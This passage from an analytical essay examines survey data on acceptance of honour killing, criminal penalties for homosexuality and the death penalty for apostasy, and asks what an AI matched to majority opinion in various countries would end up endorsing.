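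Pew compares attitudes toward accused men and women mostly by the "never" answers, which hides some of the difference in the other answers. In Egypt the gap between accused men and women is 10 points for "never" but 26 for "often" or "sometimes". In Iraq there is no majority for accepting the killing of an accused man. Of Muslims there, 21% said "often", 17% "sometimes", 21% "rarely" and 33% "never", and 8% gave no answer. In Afghanistan there is a majority, with 34% "often", 25% "sometimes", 14% "rarely", 24% "never" and 2% giving no answer. Uzbekistan is unusual because Muslims there were more willing to accept killing a man than a woman. "Dishonour" may have made them think of different offences for men, such as serious crimes.

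Similar answers about men and women do not mean that families treat them similarly. In Pakistan the two sets of answers are fairly close, yet *Making Sense of Honor Killings* (Aksoy and Szekely, 2025) reports that a Pakistani human rights organisation recorded 1,096 female and 88 male victims of honour crimes in 2015. Jordanians may have been more open about a double standard that also exists elsewhere.

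### Religious observance and sharia

Pew found no consistent link between these views and religious observance, age or sex. In most countries, Muslims who pray several times a day were as likely as those who pray less often to say that honour killing is never justified. Pew also notes that neither the Quran nor the hadith, the collected reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, condones the practice. The Amman study likewise found no connection with religion, although boys there were more than twice as likely as girls to approve.

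Support for sharia as the law of the land was a better predictor in some places. In nine countries, Muslims who wanted it were significantly less likely to say that killing an accused woman is never justified. In Albania, 34% of those who favoured sharia said "never", compared with 74% of those who opposed it. The figures were 44% and 74% in Tunisia and 31% and 53% in Lebanon. Even so, more than 60% of sharia's supporters in Kazakhstan and Bosnia said "never", so wanting sharia does not imply approval of such killings.

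Afghanistan and Iraq are not among the nine countries, but Pew found that 99% of Afghan Muslims and 91% of Iraqi Muslims wanted sharia as official law, which left very few opponents to compare them with. Where the link appears, it may come from broader conservatism about the family. In ten of the 23 countries, supporters of sharia were also more likely to say that a wife must always obey her husband.

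Religion may matter more in Kuwait, where Pew did not ask these questions. *Who Supports Honor-Based Violence in the Middle East?* (2018) reports a telephone survey of 1,050 Kuwaiti citizens. Attachment to a tribe, religiosity and support for political Islam were the strongest predictors of support for honour-based violence, which includes violence short of killing. The youngest Kuwaitis were the most accepting of this violence, so support may not fade as older people die.

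### Newer evidence from Arab countries

The Arab Barometer, a research network that polls Arab countries, asked about honour killing indirectly in 2018 and 2019. Its questionnaire (Arab Barometer, 2019) used a list experiment, as the Ethiopian researchers who studied wife-beating did. One group of respondents counted how many of four behaviours they would generally approve of: a husband divorcing his wife, marriage of girls under 16, abortion of an unwanted child and suicide. Another group heard the same list with honour killings added. If the first group approved of 1.00 behaviours on average and the second of 1.25, the estimated approval of honour killings would be 25%.

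The Jerusalem Post's *‘Honor killing’ more acceptable in Arab world than homosexuality* reports results of 27% in Algeria, 25% in Morocco and 8% in the Palestinian territories. Metro Weekly's *Arab nations are more accepting of honor killings than homosexuality, study says* adds 21% in Jordan and 14% in Sudan. None of these figures is close to a majority. They are presumably estimates from the list experiment, since the questionnaire has no other item on honour killing.

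They also fit poorly with Pew's results for the same places.

| Place | Pew, 2011–12: killing a woman is "often" or "sometimes" justified | Arab Barometer, 2018–19: approve of honour killings |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 41% | 21% |
| Palestinian territories | 37% | 8% |
| Morocco | 11% | 25% |

The two surveys do not show that approval halved in Jordan and more than doubled in Morocco, because they asked different questions. Pew described a particular case to Muslims and asked whether killing could be justified, while the Arab Barometer used the label "honor killings" and asked what people generally approve of. Someone could believe that a killing is sometimes justified without generally approving of the practice. The Arab Barometer also sampled adult citizens and not only Muslims, as its technical report shows for Algeria.

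Differences in honesty might explain part of the Moroccan result. About 17% of Moroccan Muslims gave Pew no answer about killing women, the highest share in any of the 23 countries. A list experiment could pick up approval they were unwilling to state. But differences in honesty can't explain why the Palestinian figure moved the other way.

List experiments are also imprecise. The Arab Barometer's design for Algeria called for 2,400 interviews, and dividing those people into three groups leaves about 800 in each. If the number of behaviours people approve of has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is only a plausible guess, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

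√(0.8² / 800 + 0.8² / 800) = 0.04

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so Algeria and Jordan may not differ at all. The gap between Morocco and the Palestinian territories is probably real.

None of this updates Pew's findings on the two majorities that matter most, those in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Arab Barometer doesn't cover Afghanistan, and in Iraq its interviewers asked about female genital mutilation instead of honour killing. A developer who wanted a representative AI for either country would have to rely on answers that are about 15 years old or do without survey answers.

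### Opinion and the law

In the Kuwaiti survey, half of citizens agreed that physical violence is justified as punishment for a woman's adultery, but only a third said they would support a law allowing it, with little difference between men and women. Physical violence can stop well short of killing, so this is not a third national majority for honour killing. But it shows that people do not always want to legalise what they call justified. An AI matched to the first answer would poorly represent what Kuwaitis want the law to allow.

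At the time of the survey, Kuwaiti law reduced the punishment for honour killings. Most states in the Middle East and North Africa treat such killings more lightly than other murders, according to *The Economist*'s "Arab governments are doing too little to end honour killings". The article suggests how opinion might help keep such laws in place. Kuwait's parliament offered no condolences when a man killed his sister, Sheikha al-Ajmi, who worked there. Its members may have feared her tribe's anger, and some probably approved of the killing. This is one journalist's reading of one case, and neither the article nor the Kuwaiti survey shows that a change in opinion changed the law.

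Researchers can't easily test whether approval leads to more killings, because no country in the region publishes an official count. The United Nations Population Fund has estimated that up to 5,000 women and girls are killed this way worldwide each year, and some non-governmental organisations have estimated as many as 20,000. Aksoy and Szekely say the empirical basis for both figures is unclear.

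## Homosexuality: moral disapproval and support for criminal law

Far more people condemn homosexuality than approve of honour killing, but many who condemn it may not want the state to act against it. Someone can think homosexuality is morally wrong, believe society should not accept it, or not want a gay neighbour, and still oppose sending anyone to prison for it. Respondents endorse a rights violation only if they support punishing gay people or denying them equal rights in some other way. The big international surveys rarely include questions about either.

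### Three questions that leave out the law

Pew Research Center (2026), the best recent source on moral views of homosexuality, surveyed more than 30,000 people in 25 countries between January and May 2025. According to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*, 96% of Nigerians, 93% of Indonesians and 80% of people in Türkiye called homosexuality morally wrong. South Africa had the seventh-highest share, at 49% (down from 62% in 2013), so at most six of the 25 countries had a majority who held this view.

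In Pew Research Center's older survey of Muslims, at least three-quarters of respondents in 33 of the 36 countries where interviewers asked about homosexual behaviour said it is morally wrong. The share who called it acceptable was highest in Uganda, at 12%. The World Values Survey asks whether homosexuality is "justifiable", which raises the same coding problem as its wife-beating question.

When Pew also asked in a 2019 survey of 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality, 94% of Swedes, 54% of South Africans and 7% of Nigerians said it should. "Accept" is vague, because it could mean approving of gay couples or just leaving them in peace. Afrobarometer used a more precise question in Namibia in 2024, asking whether Namibians should accept people attracted to the same gender even if they think it contradicts their own ethical views. 25% agreed and 62% disagreed, so most Namibians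 reject even a fairly minimal form of tolerance.

Afrobarometer's regular question is about neighbours. In the 2014/2015 round, people could say they would strongly or somewhat dislike having homosexuals as neighbours, would not care, or would somewhat or strongly like it. Researchers usually count those who would like it or not care as tolerant. In the 2021/2023 round, Afrobarometer (2024) found that 24% of people across 39 countries were tolerant of people in same-sex relationships. *Social Cohesion in Africa* (Tianjoky, Dryding and Cumanzala, 2026) put the figure at 22% for the 2024/2025 round, which covered 38 countries and 50,961 interviews. The two-point drop may only reflect a different set of countries or a change in wording.

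In the same round, 87% would welcome or accept neighbours of another ethnicity, 84% of another religion and 77% of another nationality, so the low figure doesn't come from a general dislike of outsiders. Acceptance of homosexual neighbours also varies widely between countries. In Cabo Verde, 73% would like or not mind having one, compared with 71% in Seychelles, 66% in South Africa and only 5% in Uganda, according to allAfrica's *Ugandans Embrace Unity in Cultural Diversity* (2026).

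### Who wants criminal penalties

People often call something wrong without wanting to ban it. In the 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Italians consider gambling morally wrong, yet Italy has a large legal gambling industry.

The United States shows the same gap for homosexuality. In May 2001, when some states still had sodomy laws, Gallup found that about 53% of Americans thought homosexual relations were morally wrong, but only 42% thought they should be illegal, and 54% thought they should be legal. At least 11% of Americans must therefore have disapproved without wanting a ban. Inferring the majority's view of the law from its view of morality would have given the wrong answer.

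There is no good reason to assume that the American gap of 11 points between moral disapproval and support for criminal penalties applies elsewhere, where it could be larger or smaller. With the same gap in Nigeria, where 96% disapprove, 85% would still want criminal penalties. In a country where 55% disapprove, only a minority of 44% would.

The best-documented majority for criminal penalties is in Nigeria. In a 2015 poll by the Nigerian firm NOIPolls, nearly nine in ten people supported the Same Sex Marriage (Prohibition) Act, which punishes entering a same-sex marriage with up to 14 years in prison. But even this poll does not measure support for criminalising gay sex itself. The act covers marriage, gay organisations and public displays of affection, so a person who mainly objects to same-sex marriage might support it without wanting to jail two men for having sex at home.

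The claim that majorities in Uganda and Indonesia support criminal penalties is an inference from people's views on morality or neighbours. The inference is reasonable for Uganda, where very few people would accept a gay neighbour. It would be much less reasonable for Türkiye, where four-fifths of people call homosexuality wrong but the law does not ban it. In 2016 and 2017, ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, and the polling company RIWI asked people directly about criminal penalties in an online survey. But the survey reached only internet users, who in many poorer countries were then a young and urban minority, so it can't establish what a national majority wants.

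The World Values Survey includes questions on whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, but none on whether homosexuality should be a crime. If a developer trained a model to match the survey answers and a user asked about prison for homosexuality, the model would have to extrapolate. It could easily attribute to a population a harsher view than most of its members hold, and a test based on the survey's questions would not detect the mistake.

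### The laws in late 2026

About 66 countries criminalize sex between people of the same sex. ILGA World's *Pride Month* counted 65 United Nations member states in its May 2026 data and noted that the total had risen in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. Niger adopted its law on 11 June 2026. Colin Stewart, who runs a campaign site that keeps its own list, includes Niger and puts the total at 66 in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations* (2026). The total was above 90 at the beginning of the 2000s and had fallen to 63 before the recent increases.

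The table shows the changes that Stewart lists for 2023 onwards, along with new laws in Uganda and Iraq.

| Year | Same-sex acts became legal | New or harsher criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mauritius, Cook Islands | Uganda |
| 2024 | Namibia, Dominica, Niue | Iraq |
| 2025 | Saint Lucia | Burkina Faso, Mali, Trinidad and Tobago |
| 2026 | – | Senegal, Niger |

The penalties vary widely. Uganda's law allows life imprisonment for gay sex and death for some "aggravated" cases. Senegal's allows up to 10 years in prison, and Niger's up to 20 (Stewart, 2026, *Niger adopts anti-LGBTQ law, threatens up to 20 years in prison*). Botswana, by contrast, has deleted its remaining provisions against same-sex acts, more than six years after its courts first struck them down. Sri Lanka's parliament had a repeal bill before it in June 2026.

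These laws are weak evidence of what majorities want. Courts made five of the 13 changes in the table. They ended the ban in Mauritius, Namibia, Dominica and Saint Lucia, and restored it in Trinidad and Tobago. Military governments made three changes, in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, and elected legislatures made the other five. The bans in the three military-ruled countries may well be popular, but their governments didn't have to win a vote to pass them.

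Ghana offers stronger evidence of a link between opinion and law, because its elected parliament has twice passed a harsh anti-LGBTQ bill. The first version passed in 2024 but lapsed. Parliament approved the second by voice vote on 29 May 2026, according to Africa Confidential's *Parliament’s anti-LGBTQ law risks $3.8bn in World Bank financing* (2026). Ghana already bans sex between men. The bill would also punish identifying as LGBTQ+ with up to three years in prison, and promoting or funding related activities with up to five.

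Ghana's anti-LGBTQ+ bill is not yet law. De Barros (2026) reports in *Ghana's Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill* that the text contained errors, including in how to calculate fines, so members of parliament must cancel their May vote and vote again. In early November the majority leader promised to send a corrected version to President John Mahama that month. Politicians would be unlikely to keep reviving the bill if they expected it to lose them votes, especially after Ghana's finance ministry warned that it could cost the country $3.8 billion in World Bank funding. But not all Ghanaians who dislike homosexuality want it to be a crime. Stewart (2026) reports in *'We do not support criminalisation'* that Archbishop Cyril Kobina Ben-Smith, the head of the Anglican Church in West Africa, publicly opposed criminalisation in August.

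### When the law agrees with the majority

Wife-beating and honour killing are usually against the law, even where many people accept them and courts treat offenders leniently. A developer could therefore try to avoid the worst answers by matching a model to local opinion only where that opinion is consistent with local law. In Iraq, such a model could not endorse killing a woman for her family's honour, because the killing is a crime.

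That restriction makes no difference for homosexuality in Uganda, where the state itself commits the violation. Suppose a user in Kampala asks whether two men who live together as a couple should go to prison. A model that follows Ugandan law would answer yes, and one that matches Ugandan opinion probably would too, if the inference from the neighbour question is right. Combining the two instructions therefore doesn't produce a better answer.

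A chatbot can respect local law by reporting it accurately. Warning a Ugandan man about the penalty he risks may protect him. The problem arises only when the chatbot treats the law as a reason to say that he deserves the penalty.

Criminal laws against homosexuality and public disapproval of it did not develop separately, which weakens the argument a supporter of representative AI might make that an outsider has even less standing to object when the people and their laws agree. Outright International's *Global Map* found that 48 of the 65 states that criminalised same-sex acts in January 2026 had laws with colonial origins or influences. Afrobarometer cites research by Ananyev and Poyker, who found that colonial-era Christian missions contributed to hostility towards homosexuality among African ethnic groups. A law can also shape opinion directly. In *Norris v. Ireland* (1988), the European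 Court of Human Rights noted that criminal penalties reinforce the public's prejudice against gay people.

Criminal law does not fully explain moral disapproval of homosexuality. Türkiye does not criminalise homosexuality, but most people there condemn it. South Africa's highest court struck down the country's sodomy law in 1998, but 62% of South Africans still called homosexuality morally wrong in 2013. Nor does the origin of a belief show whether it is sincere. A Ugandan whose views come from a missionary school can hold them as sincerely as anyone else. The history shows only that, when law and opinion agree, they are not two independent pieces of evidence for what a people would choose.

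### Namibia, where courts and legislators disagreed

When Namibia gained independence from South Africa in 1990, it kept the offences of "sodomy" and "unnatural sexual offences", which applied only to men. In 2001 its Supreme Court ruled against a same-sex couple in an immigration case. Bassingthwaite (2025), in *Decriminalisation*, quotes the court's view that equality before the law did not extend to "each person's sexual relationships", and notes that the government based most of its later arguments on that ruling.

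The Supreme Court departed from its earlier position in May 2023. Two foreigners had married Namibian citizens of the same sex abroad, and the immigration ministry had refused to recognise their marriages. JURIST's *Namibia Supreme Court rules in favor of recognizing foreign same-sex marriages* (2023) reports that the court ruled the ministry must recognise them. One of the five judges dissented, and opened the dissent by appealing to what most Namibians supposedly believe.

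Legislators quickly passed two bills in response, according to Amnesty International, and in October 2024 the president signed a marriage act that defines marriage as between a man and a woman. Abigail Solomons, a human rights practitioner, calls the act a direct response to the 2023 ruling (allAfrica's *New Report Considers LGBTQI+ Rights After Landmark Rulings* (2026)). Two years later it had not taken effect. Namibia's justice minister told parliament in September 2026 that same-sex couples can't marry in the country and that the state recognises their foreign marriages only for immigration (The Namibian's *Same-Sex Marriage Remains 'Illegal' in Namibia* (2026)).

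The activist Friedel Dausab challenged Namibia's sodomy laws. The government replied that a democratically elected parliament had considered the question and decided to keep them. It also argued that the constitution's drafters had deliberately left sexual orientation out of the list of protected grounds. In June 2024 three judges of the High Court of Namibia rejected both arguments in *Dausab v The Minister of Justice* (2024).

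The judges first noted that the law punished men for acts that were legal between a man and a woman. Under Namibia's constitution, such a difference needs a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the judges could not find one. "What threat does a gay man pose to society", they asked. They held that enforcing private moral views that rest largely on prejudice is not a legitimate purpose, even if the majority shares them. They also concluded that the harm the laws did to gay men, such as fear, blackmail and violence, outweighed any reason for keeping them. The prison service had also cited the offences as its reason for refusing to give inmates condoms.

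Namibia's government appealed to the Supreme Court in July 2024, according to the Human Dignity Trust's *Dausab v The Minister of Justice Case Digest*. In June 2026, Stewart still listed Namibia among the countries that had decriminalised same-sex acts.

Afrobarometer surveyed Namibians in 2024, the year of the ruling, so opinion and law can be compared on several points.

| Issue | Opinion in 2024 | Law in September 2026 |
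|---|---|---|
| Sex between men | No direct figure | Legal since June 2024 |
| Same-sex marriage | 68% opposed | Not allowed |
| Same-sex marriages from abroad | No direct figure | Recognised for immigration only |
| The same rights as heterosexuals | 64% opposed | The High Court ruled that the sodomy laws were unfair discrimination |
| A homosexual neighbour | 51% would like it or not mind | – |

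Following the law and matching public opinion still lead to the same answer on marriage within Namibia, but they might not on sex between men. A model that followed Namibian law would have had to reverse its answer on sex between men when the court ruled on 21 June 2024, although nothing suggests that public opinion changed that day. The model would have to reverse its answer again if the government won its appeal. Requiring a model to follow local law therefore ties its moral answers to the outcome of particular lawsuits. It also leaves open how the model should treat a marriage act that the president has signed but the government has not brought into force.

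It is less clear how an opinion-matching model should answer when asked whether sex between men should be a crime. Since 64% of Namibians oppose equal rights, a majority might want to keep the old offences. But 51% would accept a homosexual neighbour, which would be odd if they thought that neighbour belonged in prison. At least 15% must both accept a homosexual neighbour and oppose equal rights, so the two questions evidently don't measure a single level of tolerance from which a developer could infer views on the criminal law.

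Religion doesn't help much in predicting Namibians' attitudes to homosexuality either. Two-thirds say they can't both follow their religion and accept people in same-sex relationships, yet the most religious were the least likely to object to homosexual neighbours. Among them, 42% objected, compared with 50% of people who don't practise their religion and 54% of atheists.

The UDHR promises everyone equal protection of the law, so the 64% who say that gay Namibians should not have the same rights are endorsing a rights violation, whatever they think about prison. Some may have been thinking only of marriage or adoption, and it is disputed whether the declaration gives same-sex couples a right to marry. But the question was about equal rights in general, and the majority is too large to be explained by the margin of error. Namibia is also among the most tolerant of the African countries that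 Afrobarometer surveys. A model that matched the majority view there would tell gay Namibians that they should have fewer rights than other people.

The court case also raises the question of what it means to represent Namibians. A survey records what they tell an interviewer, while parliament passes laws on their behalf. The constitution, written in the name of "We the people of Namibia", limits what parliament may do. In the 2023 case, the Supreme Court accepted that legislation can be evidence of the people's values but held that judges must decide what the constitution protects. It quoted the South African judge Arthur Chaskalson, who argued in a 1995 death penalty case that courts would not need to interpret a constitution if public opinion were decisive. An AI matched to surveys has no equivalent of a court that can rule against public opinion.

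A developer could reply that the model should represent people's deeper values, including those in their constitution, instead of their answers to single questions. The High Court quoted a version of this idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He argued that a common opinion about homosexuality may mix prejudice, rationalisation and personal aversion, and that the public's own morality holds that these do not justify restricting another person's freedom. If so, someone who refuses to enforce the majority's view of homosexuality may be following a principle the majority also holds.

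This argument, though attractive, makes a factual claim about what most Namibians believe, and the judges cited no evidence for it. Afrobarometer's results are evidence against it. When its interviewers asked whether people should accept those attracted to the same gender despite their own ethical objections, which is close to Dworkin's principle, 62% of Namibians said no.

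## The death penalty for leaving Islam

Pew Research Center's survey of Muslims asked whether respondents favoured or opposed "the death penalty for people who leave the Muslim religion". They could choose only those two answers, so readers don't have to interpret a rating of 2 or an answer like "rarely". A person who answers "favor" endorses a law that breaches both the right to life and the freedom to change religion. Although the question is clear, writers have often misreported the results, and three different figures for Egypt are in circulation.

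### Three figures for Egypt

In Pew Research Center's survey, 88% of Egyptian Muslims favored the death penalty for leaving Islam, 10% opposed it, and 1% gave no answer. These results are on page 219 of the full report, under question Q92b in the topline, which lists exact question wordings and results. Pew's chapter on sharia gives 86%, but that figure covers only Egyptian Muslims who want sharia as the law of the land.

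The third figure, 64%, comes from a 2013 Washington Post article by Max Fisher, which survives uncorrected as WWRN's *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty*. Fisher thought Pew had not published a figure for all Muslims, so he multiplied the 74% who wanted sharia by the 86%:

0.74 × 0.86 = 0.64

This is the share of Egyptian Muslims who want both sharia and the death penalty for apostasy. It leaves out everyone who wants the death penalty but not sharia. To get total support, Fisher would have had to add the other 26% of Muslims, multiplied by their own rate of support, x:

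0.74 × 0.86 + 0.26 × x = 0.88

By this calculation, roughly 94% of the Egyptian Muslims who did not say they wanted sharia still favoured executing people who leave Islam.

The pseudonymous blogger Fred (2015) confirmed this with Pew's raw data in *A Fact-Check of Bill Maher and His Critics*. In Egypt, 63.8% of Muslims favoured both, 88.46% favoured the death penalty, and only 0.86% opposed both. The longer version on Fred's blog, Empethop (2015), reproduces the instructions to interviewers, who were to ask every Muslim respondent the question except in Iran, Morocco and Uzbekistan.

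The wrong figure, 64%, spread widely after the comedian Bill Maher said on television in October 2014 that "like 90%" of Egyptians supported the penalty. Many commentators cited it to correct him. The Washington Post later changed its Egyptian figure to 88% but introduced an error for Pakistan, giving 62% instead of the topline's 75%. With so many copies of the 64% figure online, even a chatbot that only tried to report Egyptian opinion could easily get it wrong.

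The 94% is surprising, because one would expect people who don't want sharia to be less supportive of one of its harshest punishments. According to Empethop, Egypt and Jordan are the only countries where support was higher among all Muslims than among those who wanted sharia. The Egyptian gap is probably too large to be chance in a survey of this size. Some respondents may have seen no need to make sharia official, since 39% of Egyptian Muslims thought the country's laws already followed it very or somewhat closely. Others may have seen apostasy more as betrayal than as a breach of religious law. Fisher notes that in Islam's first years, leaving the faith also meant deserting a community under siege, a crime akin to treason. The interviews also took place during the parliamentary elections of late 2011, so respondents may have taken a question about sharia as a question about the Islamist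 parties.

These explanations are guesses, but almost none of the Egyptians in this survey who opposed official sharia also opposed executing converts. Developers could naturally infer the second view from the first, and they would almost always be wrong.

### Support in other countries

The table compares the multiplied figures with the topline for twelve countries.

| Country | Want sharia as law | Favour the death penalty, among those who want sharia | The two multiplied | Favour it, all Muslims | Oppose it, all Muslims |
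|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 74% | 86% | 64% | 88% | 10% |
| Jordan | 71% | 82% | 58% | 83% | 14% |
| Afghanistan | 99% | 79% | 78% | 79% | 18% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 76% | 64% | 75% | 16% |
| Palestinian territories | 89% | 66% | 59% | 62% | 29% |
| Malaysia | 86% | 62% | 53% | 58% | 23% |
| Bangladesh | 82% | 44% | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Iraq | 91% | 42% | 38% | 41% | 48% |
| Tunisia | 56% | 29% | 16% | 18% | 79% |
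| Lebanon | 29% | 46% | 13% | 17% | 81% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 18% | 13% | 16% | 77% |
| Türkiye | 12% | 17% | 2% | 8% | 89% |

Multiplying introduces little error in Afghanistan, where almost everyone wants sharia, but it understates support by 25 points in Jordan. The same calculation as for Egypt puts support among Muslims who did not say they wanted sharia at about 85% in Jordan, 70% in Pakistan, 33% in Malaysia and 30% in the Palestinian territories. The last two figures are rough because they rest on small groups and rounded percentages.

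In seven of the 37 countries in the topline, a majority of Muslims favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam. These were the first six in the table and Djibouti, where support was 62% in the 2008–2009 interviews. In 27 countries a majority opposed it. Median support was 28%, according to Pew Research Center's *Egypt’s restrictions on religion coincide with lack of religious tolerance*, and support in Kazakhstan was only about 1%. Gullickson and Ahmed (2021), in *The role of education, religiosity and development on support for violent practices*, call Maher's figure factually correct but misleading, because Egypt had the highest support of any country and levels of support elsewhere are spread evenly between Egypt's and Kazakhstan's.

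A country's answers about apostasy are also hard to predict from its answers about other kinds of killing. Most Iraqi Muslims accepted killing a woman who dishonours her family, but fewer than half favoured the death penalty for apostasy. In Jordan, twice as many people favoured executing apostates as accepted honour killing. A developer therefore can't fill gaps in the data by assuming that some populations are harsher than others on every question.

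The majority in Malaysia is less certain than the others because 19% of Muslims there gave no answer, the highest share in any of the 37 countries. But even if all of them privately opposed the penalty, the 58% who supported it would still be a majority of Malaysian Muslims.

### Whether respondents meant it

Pew notes that certain hadith state or imply that the penalty for apostasy is death, so a respondent might feel that answering "oppose" means contradicting their religion in front of a stranger. In Pew Research Center's *Conference Call Transcript*, a journalist raised social pressure. James Bell, who led the research, agreed that wanting sharia as official law was obviously a popular answer in some places, and noted that support for it was higher where the constitution or basic laws favour Islam. He was discussing sharia in general, but the same pressure could affect answers about apostasy.

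On the same call Amaney Jamal, a Princeton political scientist who advised on the survey, argued that the Arab uprisings of 2011 had made people more willing to answer honestly. Egypt allows a rough check, because Pew had asked a similar question there in April 2010, before the uprising. Pew Research Center's *Stoning Adulterers* summarises that earlier survey and reports that 84% of Egyptian Muslims favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam. In late 2011 the figure was 88%. Fear of Hosni Mubarak's government evidently didn't produce the high figure. Pressure from family and neighbours is harder to rule out, since it would have been present both times.

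Pew also asked this question only of respondents who identified as Muslim, so the people with the most at stake, those who had openly left Islam, could not answer it. Those who had left secretly had an obvious reason to give the expected answer. An AI matched to these results would take its view of apostates from a group that excludes them by definition.

### Pew's 2010 survey

Pew's 2010 survey covered fewer countries, but it reported whether respondents would favour making the death penalty for apostasy the law in their country. In the three countries with the largest majorities, the results were close to those of the later survey. In 2010, 86% favoured the penalty in Jordan, 84% in Egypt and 76% in Pakistan, compared with 83%, 88% and 75% in the later survey. This suggests that people who answered the later question wanted their government to act on it, and were not only saying what Islam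 teaches.

Results elsewhere were less stable. Opposition in Indonesia was 64% in 2010 and 77% in the later survey, while in Lebanon it fell from 93% to 81%. Nigeria is the most puzzling case. In 2010, 51% of Muslims there favoured the penalty and 46% opposed it, but in the 2008–2009 interviews only 29% favoured it and 65% opposed it. Chance can't explain a 22-point gap. The mention of making the penalty law might have changed some answers, although it would be expected to lower support, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of Nigerian Muslims. Nigeria therefore shouldn't count as a country where most Muslims want to execute apostates, and a developer who had only one of the surveys would not know that the results conflict.

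### From Muslims to whole countries

Since Pew put this question only to Muslims, its results need converting before anyone can say what a country thinks. If m is the Muslim share of the population, s is support among Muslims and n is support among everyone else, then:

national support = m × s + (1 − m) × n

No one knows n, because Pew did not ask non-Muslims. People usually assume that all non-Muslims oppose the penalty, which makes n zero. David Moore, a former Gallup vice president, does so in iMediaEthics' *Do Egyptians Want Freedom of Religion?*. About 90% of Egyptians are Muslim, so the 84% from 2010 becomes roughly three-quarters of all Egyptians, and the later 88% becomes 79%.

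Converting to national support reverses the result in Malaysia, where 58% of Muslims favour the penalty but Muslims are only about 64% of the population. If all non-Muslims oppose it, national support is 0.64 × 0.58, or about 37%. For most Malaysians to favour the penalty, over a third of non-Muslims would have to favour it too, which seems very unlikely. If all non-Muslims are opposed, 58% support among Muslims produces a national majority only where Muslims are more than 86% of the population.

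Muslims are more than 90% of the population in Jordan, Afghanistan, Pakistan, the Palestinian territories and Djibouti, so the majorities of Muslims who favoured the penalty there are also national majorities. The same is true in Egypt, which leaves six national majorities instead of seven. In Nigeria, where Muslims are about half the population, even the higher figure from 2010 would mean that only about a quarter of the country favoured the penalty.

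Under majority matching, an AI for Malaysia should therefore endorse executing apostates if the developer means it to represent Malaysian Muslims, but not if it is meant to represent all Malaysians. Counting only Muslims could be defended on the grounds that only they can leave Islam, but the person facing execution no longer accepts being a Muslim, and the Malaysians left out include the community that a convert may have joined. The developer can't determine from surveys which group's opinion should count. Even if the developer chooses the whole country, a model that matched the distribution of Malaysian answers would still endorse the penalty more than a third of the time.

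### The age of the evidence

The Egyptian interviews are now 15 years old, and those in most of the sub-Saharan countries are 17 or 18. Researchers have kept using this 2008–2012 data, as Gullickson and Ahmed did in a 2021 study of 35,400 Muslims in 35 countries. An AI matched to these results would represent the opinions of people who were adults then, many of whom have since died, but not those of Egyptians now in their twenties.

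Among Egyptian Muslims, support for executing apostates would have had to fall by about 2.5 points a year to go from 88% to below half by now. That is roughly twice the average rate at which acceptance of wife-beating has declined. If support had fallen at that slower rate of 1.3 points a year, it would now be about 20 points lower, with majorities of Muslims still in favor in Egypt (68%), Jordan (63%), Afghanistan (59%) and Pakistan (55%), but not in the Palestinian territories (42%) or Malaysia (38%). The wife-beating rate is only a rough guide, and support for the death penalty may not have fallen at all.

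Education gives some reason to expect support to decline. Gullickson and Ahmed combined the question with two others, on stoning adulterers and on punishments such as cutting off thieves' hands. Support for these punishments was generally lower among more educated and less religious people and in more developed countries. But education made less difference in countries where support was high, which is where a developer would most want to know whether opinion has changed. More schooling in Egypt may therefore have had little effect.

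### The law in Egypt

Egyptian law does not prescribe death for leaving Islam. The constitution calls freedom of belief "absolute" but makes the principles of sharia the main source of legislation, according to the US State Department's *2020 Report on International Religious Freedom*. In practice, the state makes leaving Islam difficult. Pew found that in 2011 the government prohibited Muslims from converting to other religions, and Coptic Solidarity (2026), which campaigns for Egypt's Christians, still describes administrative restrictions on conversion. Identity cards state the holder's religion and allow only Islam, Christianity or Judaism, and courts have convicted several prominent atheists, according to Humanists International.

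A model that matched Egyptian public opinion only where that opinion agreed with Egyptian law would therefore not endorse executing apostates. It could still tell a convert that the state is right to refuse to recognise their new religion, although this refusal also breaches the freedom to change religion. Where courts can sentence apostates to death, the restriction would not prevent the model from endorsing their execution, just as it fails for homosexuality in Uganda.

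### Religious freedom and the death penalty

Many of the Muslims who favour executing apostates also say they value religious freedom. Pew asked how free people of other religions were to practise their faith, and then whether this was good or bad. In Pakistan, 75% of Muslims said non-Muslims were very free, and 96% of that group called it a good thing, so 72% of all Pakistani Muslims gave both answers. Since 75% favoured death for apostates, at least 47% must have welcomed religious freedom for non-Muslims and wanted to execute people who leave Islam:

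72% + 75% − 100% = 47%

The Egyptian figures are much weaker evidence of support for religious freedom than some writers have suggested. Fisher's article reported that more than 75% of Egyptians support it, but that was the share who approved among the 31% of Egyptian Muslims who said non-Muslims were very free. Fred points out that only 24% of all Egyptian Muslims both said non-Muslims were very free and approved of this. The 24% may leave out some supporters, because someone who thought non-Muslims lacked freedom might have wanted them to have more. Empethop also counted people who approved of non-Muslims being "somewhat free" and people who said non-Muslims weren't free and regretted it, and got about 51%.

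Gallup found stronger support for freedom of religion with a more general question. In March 2009, Egyptians favoured including it in the constitution of a hypothetical new country by about three to one. Pew's 2010 results, converted to the whole population, show Egyptians favouring the death penalty for apostasy by about the same margin. Moore doubts that opinion changed so much in a year, or that the hypothetical country explains the difference. He suggests that many Egyptians understand freedom of religion as Muslims, Christians and Jews living together without discrimination, rather than as permission for a Muslim to leave Islam. Bell gave journalists a similar explanation for why many Muslims support both religious freedom and sharia, noting that in most countries, most supporters of sharia want it to apply only to Muslims.

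If this interpretation is right, Pakistani Muslims who gave both answers believe that Christians should be free to worship but Muslims should not be free to become Christians. That view is coherent, and an AI could represent it, but people who hold it still endorse a rights violation because Article 18 of the UDHR protects both freedoms.

Gallup's result makes it harder to decide what a representative AI should say. If the AI matches each survey question separately, it will tell an Egyptian user that everyone should have freedom of religion and also that a Muslim who becomes a Christian should be put to death. If it has to be consistent, the developer must decide which answer takes priority. The specific answer seems the better guide to what Egyptians think about apostasy, because people often support a general freedom while making exceptions to it. For example, an American who supports free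 speech may still want to ban threats.

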